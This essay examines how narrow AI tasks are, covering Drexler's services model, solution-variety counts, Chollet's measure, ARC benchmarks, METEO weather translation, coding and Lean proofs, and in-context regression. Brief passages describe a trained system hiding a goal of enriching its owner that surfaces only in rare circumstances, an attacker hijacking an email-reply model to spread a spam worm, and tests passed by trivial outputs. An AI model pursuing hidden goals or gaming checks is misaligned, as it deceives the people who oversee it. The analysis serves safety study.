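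Drexler revised the account in 2023 to acknowledge that one general technology, the language model, can provide many services. Developers can adapt a general model to a particular job with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a prompt. Drexler has kept his central claim. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, argues that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

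The revision makes the account more realistic but weakens the safety argument. The translation system of 2019 would have had neither a reason nor the ability to act outside its task. One built on a general model has many of the abilities needed to do so, so its safety depends much more on its goals. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that, depending on the prompt, a language model can play a system with bounded goals or one that proposes plans for world conquest. Fine-tuning and prompts keep models focused on their tasks, but Drexler called the result flawed.

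### What the trained system pursues

The argument from bounded objectives assumes that a system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but training does not guarantee this. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, compares training with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction. People doing sums are not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to take a vow of celibacy.

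Alexander argues against the claim that AI systems don't really think because they are "just" next-token predictors. One of the essay's examples is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the relevant quantities as spirals in a six-dimensional space and rotates the spirals to compare them. Nobody could have worked out this method from the training objective. The example concerns how a model computes an answer, though, and is not evidence that the model has goals of its own.

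The maze program described by Hubinger and colleagues is a closer analogy for goals. Its training objective was as bounded as a translation, since each maze ended at a red door, yet it could have learned to look for red things. Suppose a translation system had somehow acquired the goal of making its owner rich. As long as good translations served that goal, it would get the same score as a system whose only goal was to translate the current sentence well. As with an oracle rewarded one answer at a time, the system's goal could extend beyond the current sentence. Whether training would ever produce such a system depends on how learned optimizers arise.

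Drexler's partial answer is that optimization can penalize unnecessary planning as well as unnecessary action. A translation system that used computing power on schemes for its owner would be slower or larger than one that didn't, and training for efficiency would favour the one that didn't. This works only against schemes that make the system slower or larger during training. A goal that affected the system's behaviour only in unusual circumstances might need almost no extra computation or capacity, and a developer who starts from a large general model already has plenty of spare capacity.

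Operators can also impose limits from outside, such as stopping a program after ten seconds and erasing its memory between sentences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend that a model in use should normally get only its input and the computing power it needs, with no access to the internet or files. If these restrictions hold, they apply whatever goal the model has learned, but they don't control what happens to its output. If a mail program sends a model's replies without checking them, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm, even though the model only writes replies to emails.

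## How many different solutions does a task demand, and can they be counted?

A program that answers a company's email has one kind of input, one kind of output and perhaps one objective. But it may have to turn down an invitation, query an invoice and explain how to reset a router, and a method for one of these is little help with the others. The job is most clearly broad in the variety of solutions it demands. That variety is also harder to measure than the inputs, outputs or objective, because the number of methods depends on what counts as one method.

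### A count that depends on search

Solution variety has no standard unit, so the following definition is only an illustration. Fix a maximum length of L bits and a maximum running time of t steps. The solution variety of a task is the size of the smallest set of programs within those limits that leaves no instance unsolved:

V(L, t) = min { |S| : every program in S respects L and t, and for every instance x, some program in S solves x }

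Here |S| is the number of programs in the set S, and "solves" means reaching an agreed score. The definition needs both limits, L and t. Without L, anyone could join all the programs into one long program that checks the instance and runs the right part, so every task with a finite list of instances would have a variety of one. Without t, a short program could often try possible answers one after another until one worked.

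Suppose a task has 1,000 numbered instances, and each needs its own 300-bit rule. A program that stores all the rules separately needs 300 × 1,000 = 300,000 bits.

Now suppose the rules have a common structure, so that a 2,000-bit generator can produce any of them from a 20-bit index. A program that stores the generator and 1,000 indices needs 2,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 22,000 bits and gives the same answers as before.

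A third program stores no indices. It runs the generator on one index after another, checks each rule against the instance, and stops when a rule fits. If the code for searching and checking takes 3,000 bits, the whole program is 5,000 bits long. But there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible indices, so it tries about half a million rules for a typical instance. At a thousandth of a second per try, that takes almost nine minutes, while the program with the stored indices answers almost at once.

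The number of programs this task needs depends on the limits on their length and running time. If programs can be only 300 bits long, each has room for one rule, so the task needs 1,000 programs. If they can be 5,000 bits long but have to answer quickly, each can hold the generator and (5,000 − 2,000)/20 = 150 indices, so seven programs are enough. If they can be 5,000 bits long and take 20 minutes, one program is enough, because it can search.

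Whether the task demands 1,000 solutions or one depends on whether "search for a rule that fits" counts as a solution, so no single count is the true one. A count of one should not reassure someone who wants to avoid models that search, because the single program that covers everything is a search program.

A program can search for a solution only if the instance gives it a way to check its guesses. It can check whether a proposed route through a maze runs into a wall, but it can't use a list of usernames to check a guessed password, so it must store the passwords. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, a classifier trained on random noise, which they think is unlikely to benefit from compression.

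### Where one instance ends and the next begins

The definition also takes the list of instances as given, but their number depends on how finely people divide the environment. Hubinger and colleagues, whose toy model counts the instances that need completely different policies, give an example in a footnote. One environment might always have the same large-scale features but random details, while another might contain two categories of instance with little variation inside each. It is unclear which has more instances in the relevant sense.

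A cleaning robot might work in either of two towns. In Northtown, all 1,000 houses have the same floor plan, but each has a different random arrangement of furniture. In Southtown, there are two floor plans, and houses with the same plan have almost the same furniture in the same places. Southtown is more varied if we count floor plans (two versus one), but Northtown is more varied if we count furniture arrangements (1,000 versus about two).

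Hubinger and colleagues suggest holding the number fixed at every level except one and asking what happens as diversity changes at that level. This lets us compare Northtown with a third town that has the same floor plan but furniture that never moves. We can't use it to decide whether Northtown is more varied than Southtown, or to compare Go with translation, which differ at every level. Experimenters who measure the diversity of a training set avoid the problem by choosing a level and counting there.

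Dividing a task more finely can even change whether it has a solution. Suppose booking a trip means finding a flight, choosing a hotel and checking the visa rules, and each job takes a separate 2,000-bit program. If the whole trip is one instance, a program needs 6,000 bits to handle it, so there is no solution when programs are limited to 5,000 bits. If each job is its own instance, two programs are enough, because one can handle two jobs in 4,000 bits and the other can handle the third.

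The length of the shortest program that does the whole task is more stable, because the program has to produce the same behaviour whether people call the trip one instance or three. This makes bits a better unit than programs or instances, at least if running time doesn't matter.

### Chollet's generalization difficulty

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses program length to measure how far a task goes beyond what a system has seen in training. The measure is called generalization difficulty:

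GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

The full notation attaches the following conditions to these symbols:

- T is the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- C is the curriculum, meaning everything the system meets in training, its responses and the feedback it gets.
- Sol is the shortest program that reaches skill θ on T when testing begins.
- TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the situations in C.
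- H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets r for free.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chollet describes it as the fraction of the solution that the training program explains, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. It is 0 if the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the test, and close to 1 if that program is almost no help.

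In the task with 1,000 rules, suppose "good enough" means solving every instance, so the shortest solution is the 5,000-bit search program. If training covers only one instance, the shortest program that fits it is that instance's 300-bit rule. The rule can supply at most 300 of the 5,000 bits, so the generalization difficulty is at least 0.94. If training covers 100 instances, the shortest fit is the generator plus 100 indices, at 4,000 bits. That program lacks only the 3,000 bits for searching and checking, so the difficulty is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6. With 200 instances, the generator and indices would take 6,000 bits, so the search program is the shortest fit. Because it also solves the 800 instances left out of training, the difficulty falls to 0.

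The task was the same each time, and only the curriculum changed. Generalization difficulty therefore doesn't measure solution variety. The exam whose 20 questions never change has a difficulty of 0 for anyone who has seen all of them in training, however many subjects they cover. A simple task can be difficult if the training data are misleading. In Chollet's example, the task is to label points on a line, and the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is greater than 0", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that wasn't needed in the past.

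Another version of the formula more directly addresses whether two tasks need different methods. The generalization difficulty from task T1 to task T2 is H(Sol_T2 | Sol_T1) / H(Sol_T2), the share of T2's solution that someone who already had T1's solution would still need. The measure isn't symmetric. A program for long multiplication contains a routine for addition, so going from multiplication to addition requires almost nothing new, but going from addition to multiplication requires more. A designer could use this measure to decide when a merged task demands a new method, but would still have to choose how many new bits count as a new method.

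Chollet also defines a "developer-aware" version, which gives the program the system's initial state as an additional input. If the developers built the answer in, or the system learned it earlier, the difficulty is close to 0. This matters for large language models because their earlier training may have covered much of what a new task requires.

In practice nobody can calculate these quantities. Writing a 5,000-bit program that solves a task proves that the shortest solution is at most 5,000 bits long, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Chollet points out that switching languages changes them by at most a constant, because a program in one language can emulate the other. But the constant could easily be larger than 300 bits, the length of a rule in the example.

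In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, E[f(t)], where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. People can measure this by testing the model. They later add that the average alone is not enough, since one model might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the measure depends on how the tasks are counted. A model that scores 1 at chess and 0 at Go averages 0.5 if these are two equally weighted tasks, but 0.75 if chess counts as three.

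### A different rule in every puzzle

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that resembles the task with 1,000 rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid to change in the same way. The hidden rule might be to drop every shape to the bottom of the grid in one puzzle, and to recolour the largest shape in another. Every puzzle is scored the same way, by whether the output grid is right.

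ARC is about as narrow as a board game in its input format, output format and objective. But each puzzle uses a different rule, although Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the rules share some concepts. Knowledge of law or chemistry doesn't help solve the puzzles. Chollet wanted them to assume only what people may be born knowing, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes behave.

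The number of solutions also depends on the level at which they are counted. Chollet calls each ARC puzzle a task and each input grid a situation. He distinguishes a "skill program", which carries out the rule of one puzzle, from an "intelligent system", which produces the skill program from the examples. ARC needs roughly a thousand skill programs, about one per puzzle, but a single intelligent system might produce them all. In these terms, AlphaZero's training algorithm is an intelligent system and its three networks are skill programs.

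By late 2026, AI systems had almost solved the puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds an annual competition on puzzles it keeps private. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

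ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. To score 100%, a player must finish every level in no more actions than a baseline set by people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, for one of OpenAI's strongest models. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in a setup that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

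Many of these results came from systems that work like the 5,000-bit search program. The company Poetiq built one that has a language model write a program for each ARC puzzle, then runs the program and fixes its errors, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Zeng and colleagues built a similar system for the games. It writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program's predictions against what happens, and then uses the program to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games without changing the underlying models. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

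The games have different rules, but one strategy (guess the rules, test them, then plan) works for nearly all of them. Someone who writes the rules by hand therefore needs about a thousand solutions for ARC, while a system that can find the rules itself may need only one.

Other entrants have tried something more like the generator with its stored indices. Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch on the puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles. All the puzzles shared the network, but each also had its own learned set of numbers, which served as its index. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

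Search without a neural network also has limited success. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that looks for short rules using an evolutionary search guided by built-in pattern matchers. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time for each. There are so many possible rules that a good search depends on knowing which to try first, and large language models provide far more of that knowledge.

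That knowledge takes up space, so "one program" may understate how much the model contains. Faisal mentions a fairly small model (76 million parameters) that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. At 16 bits per parameter, even this model takes up about 1.2 billion bits, enough to store a set of 1,000 separate 300-bit rules about 4,000 times. A high score could come from one general method for finding rules or from a vast collection of tricks. If the test puzzles were new to the model, though, the score can't have come from simply memorizing the answers.

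The formal count also leaves out memory, which affects how many instances one program can handle. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model. A fuller definition would therefore limit a program's memory as well as its length and running time.

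ARC's puzzles also have much more in common than the email program's jobs do, because every puzzle involves changing a coloured grid, even though the rules differ. Dhar and colleagues compared language models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people choose between models' answers, and found that people did not always prefer the model with the higher ARC score. Success on ARC is good evidence that a system can discover many unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that it can do many different jobs.

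### What a task requires and what it permits

V(L, t) is the minimum number of programs a task requires. Most tasks permit many others, and training might find any of them. In modular addition, for example, counting starts again after a fixed number, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. One short program solves every instance, so the required variety is one.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two of the methods that small neural networks learned for modular addition. Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" method adds angles. On a 12-hour face, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

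The "pizza" method takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. If they are at angles α and β, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)| times the radius. For 9 and 5, the angle is 210°, which is the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 7 through the centre to 1, and each other sum has its own line. The network can therefore compute the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

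This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. If the circle has an odd number of positions instead of 12, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Small changes to a network's settings or starting values could change which method it learned, and some networks used more than one method at once. A table of all 144 sums (12 × 12) would also solve the clock-face task, so the task permits at least three quite different solutions but requires only one. Testing the outputs cannot distinguish between solutions that all give the right answers.

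Hubinger and colleagues give an example with even less variety: finding the way through one particular maze. A program could store the route, which takes 10,000 bits if the route has 10,000 junctions with two ways to go at each. A general program that searches for a path through any maze might take only 5,000. Storing the route is faster because the program never explores a dead end, so they expect that penalizing slow programs in training would discourage search. They expect that penalizing long programs would encourage it. A developer who trained on this single maze and favoured short programs could end up with one that searches for a path through any maze.

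## How narrow are translation and coding?

"Translation" and "coding" each cover many tasks. Translation includes converting weather forecasts into French, but also translating any text in any style. Coding includes writing a function to sort a list and finding a fault in a million lines of other people's software. We can't call either one narrow or broad without specifying which inputs can occur and which answers count as good.

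### Translating the weather

Canada publishes its weather forecasts in English and French. In the mid-1970s TAUM, a research group at the Université de Montréal, built a program called METEO to translate them. By 1973 the group had already built an experimental system that could handle most of the complexities of ordinary English. But Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, recalls that the system's rules were still incomplete, and were already so many and so complicated that no machine could load the whole program into working memory. TAUM therefore looked for a kind of English that needed fewer rules.

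Weather bulletins suited METEO well. A typical sentence is "Rain today ending late this afternoon", which has no tensed verb. Almost every sentence belongs to one of five types, which cover subjects such as wind speeds or temperatures. The most complicated type describes the general weather and has up to four parts, usually in the same order: a condition, a change in it, a place and a time. Only the condition is compulsory. METEO looked up each word in a dictionary, fitted the words to one of these patterns and generated French from the result. The language was so limited that TAUM could leave out much of its general system. METEO needed only one dictionary instead of three, as Hutchins (1978) notes, and could skip the stage that breaks words into stems and endings.

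METEO went into regular use in May 1977. According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), the program accepted only messages whose codes were on a fixed list, such as regional and marine forecasts, and ignored ice warnings and general summaries. If an accepted bulletin contained a sentence with an unknown word or unfamiliar construction, METEO sent that sentence to a human translator instead of trying to translate it. A request for a poem about snow, typed into a bulletin, would have gone to a translator, whereas AI Dungeon's fantasy theme did not screen out unrelated requests.

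METEO's task was therefore narrow in all four senses. Its inputs were weather forecasts written in set phrases, and its outputs were equally formulaic French. The only standard needed to score the outputs was whether a translator would accept them, and a few sentence patterns were enough to handle nearly every case.

Later work showed how repetitive the forecasts were. In *From the Real World to Real Words* (2005), Langlais, Leplus and colleagues tried to reproduce METEO's results from records of past forecasts. Their data had more than four million pairs of English and French sentences, but a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words. In a separate batch of about 122,000 sentences, 83% had already appeared word for word in the training data. A lookup table of past translations matched the published French for 77% of the sentences in the final test. A table of the 18,872 most frequent sentences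 did almost as well as one with all 488,786.

For sentences the table didn't contain, its translation of the closest match differed from the published translation 95% of the time. A statistical translation system handled new sentences better, and combining it with the table raised the overall match with the published translations to 79%. Both methods had an advantage because METEO itself had probably produced much of the French they learned from. Still, the task is simple enough that methods as different as a grammar, a table and a statistical system can each translate most weather bulletins.

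METEO's task stayed this narrow because people translated the rest. When the weather was dangerous, forecasters sometimes dropped the telegraphic style and wrote full sentences, as they did in a Winnipeg bulletin to warn people to look out for severe conditions. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, but Kittredge estimated that covering them would require a very great increase in program size. Of the roughly 18,000 words the translators' office had to translate each day, about 11,000 went to METEO, which translated roughly 80% of them, or about half of the office's work. In 2005, human translators still handled the weather alerts because the software couldn't.

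### Translating anything else

TAUM's next project was to translate the maintenance manuals of a military patrol aircraft. Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, gives a typical instruction from this kind of manual: "Remove fitting and drain plug." Grammatically, this could mean either removing both the fitting and the drain plug, or removing the fitting and then draining the plug. The French is different for each reading. In "Remove fitting and drain tank", which has the same form, "drain" can be a verb. To choose the right reading, a translator has to know that people drain tanks but not plugs.

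TAUM wrote facts like this one into its dictionary by hand. An evaluator estimated that one person could add no more than 450 terms a year, at about $49 each. Aircraft hydraulics manuals alone had an estimated vocabulary of 40,000 words, so entering them all at that pace would have taken one person 89 years and cost nearly $2 million. In tests, the system produced no translation for about a third of the text. After people had filled the gaps and revised the rest, the translation cost 18.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation. In 1981, the government gave up on using the system for the manuals.

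Aircraft manuals use a restricted kind of English, whereas a system that has to translate any text may need to know about plugs in one sentence and inheritance law in the next. Kittredge (1985), in *The Significance of Sublanguage for Automatic Translation*, tries to measure this difference by comparing how quickly new words appear in different types of text. In 5,000 words of agricultural market reports there were fewer than 200 different root words, and the count was levelling off. A register of foreign trademarks used more than 1,100 in the same length and showed no sign of levelling off. Kittredge thought it would be more accurate, though a lot of work, to count the grammar rules needed as the collection of texts grows.

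That second count is a practical proxy for solution variety. If the list of rules soon stops growing, a few methods cover the task. The list for weather bulletins nearly stopped growing, apart from the emergencies. TAUM's list for unrestricted English was too large for the computers of 1973 before it was complete. A single language model can now translate almost anything, but one program may contain many methods, as with the ARC puzzles.

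The output of general translation is harder to classify as narrow or broad. Any French text could be the translation of something, so the possible outputs of translation into French are as varied as French itself. But any particular source has only a few good translations, which is probably why translation feels narrow. Although the source limits what the translator may write, the translator still needs the background knowledge required to understand it.

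Translation has a single objective if someone combines its requirements into one score. Evaluators of TAUM's aircraft system rated each sentence for intelligibility, fidelity and style, and the system's overall rating was about 80% of that for human translators. A different weighting of the three would have favoured different translations. Translation can be bounded, as Drexler describes it, and still have broad inputs and a wide variety of solutions.

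### Three coding tasks

Coding tasks vary just as much, although the output is always code. They include completing a line, writing a sorting function and repairing a large repository (the collection of files that makes up a piece of software).

A line-completion tool takes an unfinished program and completes the current line. Its output is short, and one simple way to score it is to check whether it matches what the programmer went on to write. Many lines are easy to complete. After "area = width *", the next word is probably "height". But completing the line below a comment like "distance between two cities on the Earth's surface" may require spherical trigonometry. Because the unfinished program can be about anything, line completion resembles next-word prediction in having a tight output format but a great variety of problems.

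Writing a sorting function is much narrower. The request is always to write a function that puts a list in order, so one stored answer satisfies it every time. The function has to work on an endless variety of lists, but its author has to solve the problem only once. Many answers are possible. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and moves each to its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. For a million items in reverse order, insertion sort needs about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 20 million. Insertion sort might fail if the scoring rule included a time limit, but the task would still require only one answer.

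In repository repair, the system receives a fault report and perhaps thousands of files, and has to change the files to remove the fault. The size of the output is a poor guide to the variety of methods needed to find it, because very different faults could each be fixed by changing a single line. Invoices that show the wrong month for customers in Auckland suggest a mistake with time zones, while totals that are a cent too low suggest a mistake in rounding. Fixing a program that freezes when two people save at once requires understanding how parallel processes wait for each other.

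General-purpose programming languages can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, including playing chess or translating text. If the task is to write whatever program a user describes, the solution could be any algorithm.

| Task | Inputs | Output format | Objective | Solution variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating weather bulletins | Narrow: forecasts in set phrases | Narrow: equally fixed French | Single | Low: a few sentence patterns |
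| Translating any text | Broad | Broad, but tied to the source | Single, once someone combines accuracy and style | High |
| Completing a line of code | Broad: any unfinished program | Fairly narrow: one line | Single: match the programmer's line | High |
| Writing a sorting function | Narrow: one request | Broad: program text | Single: sort correctly | Low |
| Repairing a large repository | Broad: any fault in any file | Broad: program text | Single, if tests decide the score | High |

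### A proof made of code

Program text can also be mathematics. Lean, which first appeared in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician writes a theorem as a specification and its proof as a program that meets it, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand that proofs used to need.

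On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge did not publish a paper that wrote out the argument for human readers. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, or about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Written out for people, it came to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio judged that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

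A sorting function and this proof are both code. A developer might restrict a model to writing code in the hope of keeping it away from other subjects, but that restriction would still allow research mathematics.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a narrow task by every measure, because it has a single instance and a program that prints Alpöge's files now solves it. A narrow task can still be extremely hard; nobody had managed this one in more than 160 years of trying. Proving whatever theorem someone states in Lean is a larger task that requires a variety of solutions, because the files that settle the Riemann hypothesis will not settle most other questions.

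The length of the code doesn't measure variety either. On November 25, a version of the proof appeared with only about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times fewer than the original 17 million. The original length was a very loose upper limit on how long a proof has to be.

### How long the tasks have become

The software jobs that models can finish have become much longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

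A long task isn't necessarily varied. Adding up a million receipts by hand would take months but require only one method. A software job that takes a skilled person 27 hours, however, usually involves several kinds of work, such as reading unfamiliar code, designing a change, testing it and finding out why the tests fail. If the job consisted of 27 one-hour steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the result, a model would have to succeed at each step about 97.5% of the time to finish half of such jobs (0.975^27 ≈ 0.5). Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so they could do this with a lower success rate per step. But a model that was good at only one kind of step would rarely finish the job.

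METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, and the results were weaker. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does automatic checking make coding narrow?

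One objection to calling coding broad is that computers can check its results automatically. They can run a program's tests or check a Lean proof, but nothing comparable exists for a philosophical argument. On this view, models have become good at one kind of problem, the kind with an automatic check, and coding is narrow because it is a problem of that kind.

The objection is right about where progress has been fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It points out that automatic checks make both subjects natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the checks are inexpensive and reliable, developers can score millions of attempts without asking a person to judge each one.

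But a check is part of the scoring rule. It determines whether an answer is good and reveals little about how many methods are needed to produce good answers. Lean's kernel would apply the same rules to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as it does to a short proof that there are infinitely many primes, though finding the former would probably take very different mathematics. A narrow task can also lack an automatic check. METEO's task was extremely narrow, yet it had no automatic check on whether its French was right. It could detect sentences it was unable to analyse, but only people could judge the translations, and they made only occasional spot checks.

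A more careful version of the objection relies on trial and error. A short program could generate every text in order of length and run Lean's kernel on each one. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that has one. Under the definition of solution variety V(L, t), one program would then be enough for all of provable mathematics.

This program is useless with any realistic time limit t. If each character can be one of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters, and the shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines. A practical system has to know which attempts are worth making, and a theorem about primes requires different knowledge from an invoice with the wrong month. The check makes this knowledge easier to acquire in training, but the task still requires just as much of it.

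Checks on code also cover less than the objection assumes. If a test for a sorting function checks only whether the output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. Someone has to notice that the test should also compare the items in the output with those in the input. A fix to a large repository can pass every existing test and still make the program harder to maintain.

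Even the Riemann proof needed some human judgment. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out four conditions that the proof had to meet. Computers could establish that the code compiled, that it proved the intended formal statement, and that independent checkers accepted the proof. The fourth condition was that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had examined it carefully.

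They also took a precaution that a translation would rarely need. Lean files are programs, and a malicious one might interfere with the computer that checks it, so the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof. They could then establish that the theorem is true without trusting whoever wrote the 17 million lines. This precaution isn't available for ordinary software, which has to run to be useful. Code can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole, and models fine-tuned on insecure code have misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming.

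## Is regression one task or many?

A regression system predicts one quantity, such as the rent of a flat, from others, such as its floor area. Its output is a number, whereas translation and coding both produce text, which can express almost anything. Predictions are usually scored by their average squared error, which any spreadsheet can compute. The small output and simple objective make regression look like a much better candidate for a narrow task than translation or coding.

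Fitting a single line is one task. Suppose that rents in one town rise steadily with floor area. A landlord records the area x and the rent y of 100 flats, and a computer finds the line y = a + bx with the smallest total squared error. Predicting a rent then takes one multiplication and one addition. This task is narrow in all four senses, because the input and the output are single numbers, there is one objective, and the same two stored values, a and b, work for every flat.

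In another town the line has a different slope. A system for 1,000 towns could store 1,000 pairs of values and look up the right one. Or it could take in a few recent rents from the town and the new flat's area, and work out the line each time. The second design would also work in towns its developers had never heard of.

### Learning from examples in the input

The second design relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Language models do this too. Given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, they will usually produce the French for the fourth without being told to translate.

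Researchers often study this ability through in-context regression. Each input is a sequence of examples, and each sequence has its own hidden list of weights, the vector w. An example consists of several measurements, x, and a result:

y = w·x + ε

Here w·x is the sum of the measurements, each multiplied by its weight, and ε is random noise. For a flat, the measurements might be its area, its age and its distance from the station. The model isn't given w. It has to predict each result from the earlier examples in the sequence, and the next sequence may have a different w.

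Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many weight vectors a model must be trained on before it can handle new ones. Before training, they drew M weight vectors at random, with M as high as 2^20 (about a million), and each training sequence used one of them. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, each example had eight measurements, and the noise had a variance of 0.25. The model, a small transformer built like GPT-2, trained on 256 sequences at each of 500,000 steps, or 128 million in total. Only the weight vectors were reused, since the measurements and noise were drawn afresh for every sequence.

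Papers in this field call each weight vector a "task", and M is one measure of "task diversity". But the same scoring rule applies throughout, so the whole exercise can equally be called a single task whose instances differ partly in their weight vectors.

### Remembering the vectors or working them out

Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two formulas. The first is the best possible predictor for someone who knows that w is one of the M training vectors, w₁ to w_M. It checks how well each of them fits the examples so far and takes a weighted average:

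ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error of wᵢ on the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the p's add up to 1. This is the memorizing estimator, because it needs the whole list of training vectors.

The second formula, ridge regression, needs no list:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the measurements in the examples so far, y holds their results, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the weights that fit the examples best, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best predictor when each sequence gets a new vector from the normal distribution that the training vectors came from.

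The difference shows up even with one measurement and two training weights, 1 and −1. Suppose the true weight is 1, but noise turns the first result, for x = 1, into 1.4. The memorizing estimator gives almost exactly 1, because −1 fits badly. Ridge regression gives 1.4/1.25 = 1.12, which is slightly worse. Suppose instead that the true weight is 2, which never occurred in training, and the first result is 2. The memorizing estimator gives 1 again and can never give more, however many examples follow. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 32/16.25 ≈ 1.97 after 16 identical examples.

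With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the memorizing estimator. It did about as well as possible on the training vectors and badly on new ones. With more vectors, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The memorizing estimator also approaches ridge regression as its list grows to cover the space of possible vectors, but the transformer did so with far fewer vectors.

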